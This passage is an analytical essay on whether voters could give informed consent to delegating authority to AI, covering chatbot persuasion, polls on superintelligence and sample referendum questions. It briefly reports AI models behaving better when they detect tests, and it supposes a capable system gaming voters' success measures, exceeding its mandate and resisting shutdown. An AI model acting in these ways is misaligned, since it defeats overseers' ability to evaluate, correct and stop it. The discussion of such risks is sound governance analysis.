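A chatbot that informs voters can also persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging whether that influence is welcome by comparing it with the influence of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and state their opinions again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

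Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and recruited 4,088 people to talk to one of six leading AI models. Three quarters discussed the proposals and the rest talked about travel. On average, discussing the proposals moved opinions in much the same directions as the polls had, and talking about travel did not. About 44% of those who discussed a proposal said the chatbot had changed their views.

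The resemblance was only partial, because the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the deliberative polls but not after the chatbot conversations. Individual opinions also spread slightly further apart after the conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, which a stranger with different politics wouldn't do, but they haven't tested this explanation.

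If a chatbot shifts opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll, that is weak evidence that its influence is legitimate, because a false argument can push people the same way as a true one. Deliberative polls are also open to dispute as a standard, since experts choose what participants read. Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about how chatbots should behave, which has little in common with most ballot measures.

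The six models influenced people in very similar ways, which is reassuring if the worry is that one company's model will tilt a vote. But if the models share a mistake, the voters who consult them will share it too, and their errors won't cancel out as Condorcet's theorem requires.

### Can these methods work on technical questions?

Ireland's two famous successes were on moral questions that people could connect with their own lives. On the day of the marriage vote, the Irish also decided whether to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21, another subject the Convention had considered. Democratic Audit's *The legalisation of same-sex marriage in Ireland was a triumph* (2015) reports that this question received little attention and hardly anyone campaigned. About 73% voted no. Evidently, an assembly alone can't make people interested in a question.

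Suiter and colleagues consider moral questions the harder test for assemblies, because people hold fixed opinions on them and resist new information. By that reasoning, assemblies should be well suited to technical transfers of authority. Hewitt and colleagues cite a deliberative poll in Denmark on joining the euro, a highly technical transfer, as evidence that participants learn from the process.

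These views are compatible. Few people study a technical question, but those who do can learn a lot, partly because they have few opinions to defend. The Stanford researchers note that people with little political knowledge are the least likely to use a voter guide. In the Californian experiment, less knowledgeable people did find the chatbot less of a chore than the guide, judging by the payment they wanted for answering another question, but only after they had seen their scores. A statement that arrives with the ballot paper, as the official booklet does in Switzerland, should therefore reach more of these people than a website they have to look for.

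### What better information does for consent

These aids help most with the first test of consent, whether the relevant information was available. A page setting out the main facts and the arguments on both sides would have supplied what the Danish government's patent leaflet left out. The aids help less with the second test, whether voters understood the information, because they mainly benefit the people who use them, and the benefits may not last.

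Assemblies and chatbots can't make refusal a real option if the government intends to go ahead anyway, and they can't give voters a way to withdraw their approval later. At most, they can warn voters of these problems. A chatbot gives a useful answer when it tells voters that the proposal doesn't specify who will supervise the new authority.

Some tools instead make people more willing to accept a decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an interactive display that let people explore other participants' experiences and hear them in those participants' own voices. In an experiment with 181 people, those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate, even though every decision went against their stated preference. Such a display could help the losing side accept a fair result, but a government could also use it to win acceptance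 of a transfer it had never properly explained.

Assemblies can do more about the fourth test, whether voters approved something specific, if they meet early enough. Oregon's panels receive a finished measure and can only explain it. Ireland's assemblies met before the government had drafted its amendments, so members could influence what voters were asked. With a treaty, that would mean calling the assembly before negotiations begin and asking it which powers the country should be willing to hand over and who should supervise their use.

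## Could voters give informed consent to delegating authority to AI?

People who want the public to approve AI may mean either of two decisions. A country could vote on whether companies may build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, or on whether a public body may let an AI system make binding decisions, such as who receives a welfare payment. Only the second vote would approve a transfer of authority in the usual sense. But a superintelligence that nobody could control might gain power over people without any public body agreeing to it.

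### Who wants the public to approve AI?

The best-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

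The statement includes no method for measuring buy-in, and its supporters describe the condition differently. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed it, writes of "widespread public consent" in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Baroness Foster, a member of the House of Lords, has called it "public consensus". A 52% yes vote might count as consent, but hardly anyone would call it a consensus.

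Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", according to *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*. He has a point. A concrete version would have to name a majority and say whose votes count, and some signatories would probably drop out. Others may never want the ban lifted. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. For someone with that view, the condition is closer to a veto than a way of obtaining consent.

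In January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked for rules before the technology exists. His model was Baroness Warnock's committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable and wanted an ethics commission instead. No speaker asked for a referendum, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd, mentioned public trust mainly as something that would help people adopt AI.

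AI companies have asked for public involvement too. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that people around the world should "democratically decide" the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but said the company didn't yet know how to arrange this. It also argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and might require something like global surveillance. So the public would help set limits on a technology it had no obvious way to refuse. Two years later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", as Gioino (2026) reports in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*.

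The political theorist Hélène Landemore advised OpenAI's programme for public input, which paid ten teams to test methods. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she writes that the programme achieved far less than the company's reach made possible. Her own three-stage plan is the most explicit proposal for a popular vote.

1. Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and the best models turn the answers into a draft global constitution for it.
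2. People discuss the draft with one another online and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, "ideally combined with referenda where possible", and a global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the draft.

The result would carry moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it. An obvious difficulty is that AI companies would run the first stage, using their own models to question people and summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges this and cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that leading models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. The companies would also have considerable control over the agenda for rules meant to restrain them.

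Some people go further and argue that nobody may create superintelligent agents without a worldwide referendum. Others, such as the New York politician Alex Bores, want less. He founded Who Decides in September 2026 to give Americans a say in how AI develops, and he plans to do this by building a shared agenda among advocacy groups. None of these proposals specifies what majority a vote would need, so a country that adopted one would still have to decide whether 51% was enough.

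### What people tell pollsters

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September and October 2026.

- In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).
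- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of US adults would make AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. Given four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.
- Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.
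- A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had the support of 68% of voters, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). It would prevent superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until there were sufficient safety mechanisms, as the petition *Congress*, by Food & Water Watch, explains.
- Who Decides commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide AI's future, and not billionaires in Silicon Valley, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*.

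Support for stopping ranges from 30% to 68% in these polls, and differences in the options offered probably explain much of the gap. Someone whose first choice is for companies to slow down can still say yes to a pause if the poll offers nothing milder. The Sanders–Casar bill also bundles a ban with a pause, so its supporters may include people who want only one of them. And a question that sets the public against billionaires strongly steers respondents toward the public's side.

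A poll differs from a vote in that nobody has campaigned, nothing happens as a result, and the sample includes people who wouldn't vote. In Alberta, opposition to the constitutional proposals grew by about 20 points between the August poll and the vote. Opinion on AI may change just as easily, since the voters in the Who Decides poll ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

Voters may act on AI more readily when it affects them locally. In *AI Needs Your Help. So Does Humanity*, Grech (2026) claims that dozens of American communities voted in November 2026 on banning data centres or ending their tax breaks, and that all but one measure passed. Grech is a commentator who does not list the votes, so his count needs some caution. Those votes were also about power bills, water and noise, which people can judge without an opinion on who should control AI.

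Very few people have replied when governments have formally asked for opinions on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines one consultation each in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 comments. The American figure is about one comment per million people. None of the three governments had advertised widely, so the low numbers may be due more to people not knowing about the consultations than to a lack of interest.

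The polls also don't show what a no vote would mean. Unsure voters tend to favour the status quo, and companies are now allowed to build superintelligence without asking anyone. In a referendum on a ban, these voters would therefore tend to vote against it, which would protect the companies. If the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence were already in force, they would tend to keep it.

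### Can voters know what they are approving?

In 2014 the Danish government could at least tell voters accurately what the patent treaty said. An AI developer knows far more about its system than the public does, but even the developer can't fully predict how the system will behave. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then behave better than they would elsewhere, which makes good test results harder to rely on.

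Britain's AI Security Institute can test models only if the companies agree. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko wanted the government to consider legally requiring companies to open their models for testing. That would help with information developers withhold, but not with what they don't know.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) similarly distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Rost's example of hidden reasoning is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in 2016, with warnings about its limits, although the developer kept its workings secret. Later research found that its predictions were no better than those of untrained volunteers who were given very little information. A legislature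 could end the secrecy by making the developer publish the method, but that wouldn't solve the problem of a system that nobody understood.

People can give informed consent even when the outcome is uncertain. Patients join trials of drugs whose side effects nobody knows yet, and their consent is valid if the doctors are open about this. A government could likewise ask voters to approve a trial of an AI system, provided it told them what the tests had failed to establish and promised to monitor the results.

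Making the ballot question specific is harder, because developers replace their leading models within months. The Swiss parliament passed its second identity law nine months before the vote. On that timetable, people voting on a named AI model might be approving one the government no longer used, while a question that named no model could cover any system.

Danes approved a patent court without choosing its judges, who change over time, as AI models do. But a court usually replaces its judges a few at a time, and the new ones inherit the old rulings and work beside colleagues who made them. A new model can change every decision at once. It would be better for voters to approve a task and a standard that each new version must meet before anyone uses it. Whoever runs the tests would have considerable power, so the ballot question would also have to name the tester.

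### Could voters say no, or change their minds later?

Voters can realistically refuse to let AI decide welfare claims, because officials can carry on deciding them. But one country's refusal to allow superintelligence wouldn't stop another from building it. Lord Markham told the Lords that he feared North Korea or al-Qaeda developing it first more than the West developing it. Lord Hunt had already argued that countries had agreed to limit nuclear and chemical weapons in difficult times. They disagree partly about whether anyone could check compliance, since Markham thinks AI is much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

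Voters can still give valid consent when refusing could mean falling behind other countries, but not when whoever is asking for their consent has unfairly removed the alternatives. If a company tells voters that refusing is pointless because its rivals will build superintelligence anyway, and the rivals tell their own voters the same, the companies have jointly created the pressure that each cites. A government negotiating a joint halt would give voters a much fairer choice than any single company can.

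Withdrawing consent later may be even harder, because institutions come to depend on the systems they use. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a week and has 500 officials who each decide 20. It hands the decisions to an AI system and stops replacing the 15% of officials who leave each year. After five years it has about 222 officials, who could decide about 4,400 claims a week. If voters then withdrew their approval, the backlog would grow by more than 5,500 claims a week.

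Voters would keep the legal right to take the power back, but doing so would hurt far more than refusing to delegate it in the first place. In Romer and Rosenthal's model of agenda setting, voters accept worse proposals when the fallback gets worse, so the agency could keep the system on terms that voters would originally have rejected. The remedy is to keep enough trained officials to resume the work, but that costs money, and saving on staff was probably a main reason for using the system.

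### When there is no single decision to vote on

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of what people do, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, might worry less about angry taxpayers.

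People could give up control to AI without anyone proposing it, because each step could look sensible to whoever took it. A company automates a task to cut costs, its competitors have to follow, and a ministry adopts the same tools because they work. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder for people to resist in another, since companies that no longer need many workers can still spend money on influencing politics.

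Gradual delegation to AI is awkward for referendums, which need a date and a text. Suppose each adoption of an AI system hands over 2% of the decisions that officials still make. After 35 adoptions, officials make less than half of the decisions they originally made, yet no single adoption was large enough to justify a national vote. Norway's exception for transfers that don't intrude much on national powers would presumably apply to every one.

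Government agencies tend to adopt AI piecemeal. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites a 2020 report on AI use across 142 American federal departments and agencies, which found recurring problems with documentation, transparency and oversight. He also points out that search engines and social networks already determine much of what people see. No public body gave them that power, so a rule requiring votes on transfers of authority would not have applied to it.

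Rost describes how an AI system's authority might also grow within a government that started with a clear limit. A legislature sees the system do one job well and gives it another by ordinary law. In a crisis, the system exceeds its mandate, and politicians approve this afterwards because it worked. Since most policy problems overlap, the system can always find a reason to deal with a neighbouring one. Legislators may properly authorise every extension and still give away much more authority than they meant to.

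The larger forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment* is uncertain. People still write the laws and could restrict AI if they disliked the results, and earlier waves of automation didn't make governments indifferent to voters. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that institutions still depended on human work and judgement after those earlier waves. But the narrower point about voting doesn't depend on that forecast, because Norway has the same problem with ordinary treaties.

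A country could vote on the total authority it has delegated to AI. The government would keep a public register of the binding decisions that AI systems make, and hold a vote at fixed intervals or when AI's share of an agency's decisions passed some limit, such as a quarter. Any limit would be arbitrary. Agencies could also stay under it by having officials sign whatever the system recommends, though an official who signs 300 recommendations a day decides very little. The EFTA Surveillance Authority does something similar when it adopts decisions on Norwegian energy that an EU agency has drafted.

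### Can people supervise an authority much more capable than they are?

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Central bankers know far more about money than most legislators, but legislators can follow the bankers' explanations with help from their own economists. Legislators can also see whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge, and these checks still work if the explanations are poor.

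He then imagines an AI system that exceeds every human institution in most areas of policy. He gives it a limited mandate, a legal override and regular renewal by people, and he assumes that it tries to do its job. He concludes that the checks would now fail together, because understanding its reasons, judging its results and knowing when to replace it would all need an ability that the supervisors lack.

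If three independent checks each catch 70% of serious mistakes, fewer than 3% of those mistakes get past all of them. If all three checks depend on the same judgement, and that judgement is right 70% of the time, 30% get past.

Regular votes on whether to renew the system wouldn't solve the problem, because voters' consent would become less and less informed. Voters would have to judge the system by its results, but it could predict how they would measure success and tailor its behavior to those measures. It might also have changed society so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it.

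An obvious objection is that Rost defines the system as one people can't follow and then finds that they can't follow it. He answers that his criteria produce mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't biased against everything. This is a fair defense of the criteria, but much of the conclusion still comes from the definition. People can also often check an answer they could never have found, as when a computer verifies a long proof. Such checking would help more with an engineering claim than with a policy whose effects take ten years to appear.

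Rost acknowledges that several AI systems checking one another might avoid some of the failures. If people can't see the system's reasoning only because they lack the tools, researchers may eventually build them. His argument doesn't apply to a program that decides housing claims today, because an experienced official can review a claim and tell whether the program got it wrong. For a far more capable authority, though, his argument is a reason to hold any vote before people depend on it, because a later vote to renew it would be much weaker evidence of consent.

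### The case for asking voters anyway

Voters don't need to understand how an AI model works to decide who should hold a power, who answers for mistakes and how to take the power back. Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but hardly anyone thinks this makes its mandate invalid. The Swiss identity votes suggest that people find questions about control and accountability manageable.

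Expertise doesn't settle these questions. Rost discusses what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that people who know more are therefore entitled to rule. An AI developer may know best how often its system makes errors, but its opinion on whether a machine should be able to refuse someone housing support counts no more than a claimant's, because that is a question about how people want to live together.

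Abiri argues that authorities can make AI decisions acceptable without explaining every output. They should set the rules in institutions that people already recognise, publish them in plain language, give reasons for important decisions, and let people challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer. Voters can understand and compare these measures. But Abiri is concerned with whether people believe a power is rightful, and a skilful government could create that belief around an unfair system. Consent therefore also requires an appeal process that actually works.

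There is some evidence that people have views on who should control AI. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. A regulation that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. People also preferred government control to company control, but this preference was only about a quarter as strong, and they had no clear preference between the two for AI used at work. So they seem to have distinguished between kinds of power, although people who are forced to choose will give an answer even if they have no opinion.

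For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most popular single answer was "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, but some people may have meant it literally. Among the institutions, people most often chose partnerships, either between countries or between government and business. A campaign on who should manage such AI would therefore begin with many people undecided or distrustful of every option.

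On balance, the case that voters could give informed consent is convincing where people can find an AI system's mistakes and could do its work themselves if necessary. It gets weaker as either condition stops holding, because voters then have no good options for taking the power back.

### Two ballot questions

Suppose a government wants AI to decide benefit claims and plans a referendum. It might ask the following question.

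> Should the government use artificial intelligence to make faster and fairer decisions on benefit claims?

A more specific version could read like this.

> May the Benefits Agency let a computer system decide housing benefit claims from 1 January 2028, on the following conditions? The system may not decide any other kind of claim. Anyone it refuses can have an official decide the claim afresh within 14 days, and keeps any existing payment until then. The national auditor checks 2,000 random decisions every six months and publishes the error rate, and the agency must stop using the system if it makes more errors than officials did. This permission ends on 31 December 2030 unless voters renew it, and until then the agency must keep enough trained officials to take over within three months. If most voters say no, officials will keep deciding these claims.

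The five tests for informed consent give quite different results for the two questions.

| Test | Vague question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Leaves out whether AI would advise or decide, and who answers for errors | States the power, who holds it and what follows from a no |
| Understanding | Easy to read, but takes for granted that decisions would be faster and fairer | Longer, but voters can picture being refused and appealing |
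| Refusal | A no could mean no AI at all or a slightly different plan | A no keeps officials in charge |
| Specificity | Covers every benefit and any system | Covers one benefit, and any system that passes the audit |
| Withdrawal | No end date | Ends by itself, with officials ready to take over |

A yes to the vague question might later serve as a mandate for automatic refusals of disability benefit, which many yes voters would not have accepted. The specific question rules this out. Voters must accept or reject several conditions together, but the conditions depend on one another, and hardly anyone would want to grant the power without a right of appeal.

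Even with a specific question, voters would need to know how accurate the system had been in trials and how often officials get claims wrong. An official booklet should include those figures and a section by the proposal's opponents. The question also relies on the auditor to measure the error rate. If the auditor checked 2,000 decisions and the true error rate was 5%, the estimate would usually be within one percentage point. But a group that makes up 1% of claimants would account for only about 20 of those decisions. If the system got a quarter of that group's claims wrong, the auditor might easily find anywhere from two to nine errors. Small groups would need separate, larger samples.

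Appeals can't replace the audit, because many people don't appeal. If the system wrongly refused 1,000 people and 200 of them appealed to an official, the other 800 would still go without money they were entitled to. In the late 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was much cruder than AI, sent wrongly calculated debts to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and many of them paid without contesting the debt.

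Parliament could impose the same conditions without a referendum, and claimants would be almost as well protected. A referendum would add a public argument about whether a machine should have this power, and a date on which the agency would have to defend its record to voters. That may not justify the expense for housing benefit alone, but the expense is easier to justify for a system that would decide claims for every benefit, or one that the agency couldn't readily replace with people.

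### Who should vote?

A country's own voters are the obvious people to ask about housing benefit, which mainly affects them, but superintelligence could affect everyone, and no existing electorate covers the whole world. In a single worldwide vote, about a third of the population would be in India and China, and China's government doesn't allow free national campaigns. If each country had one vote, Nauru would count as much as India. Landemore's first stage would reach an enormous number of people, but even the billion who use ChatGPT each month are only about an eighth of the world's population.

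The more realistic method is a treaty that each country approves under its own rules, as European countries have done. Such a treaty would depend heavily on the countries where companies build the most advanced systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national rules on AI, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose consent would matter most, although the American poll by Sargent and colleagues suggests that support for cooperation depends on how the question is asked.

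People who aren't born yet can't vote, so the best protection for them is to avoid decisions they couldn't reverse. Voters in 2030 could end the housing benefit scheme by not renewing it, whatever voters in 2027 had thought. Lord Browne warns that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could resist being shut down. If he is right, an expiry date would be useless, and a majority today would be deciding for everyone who came later.
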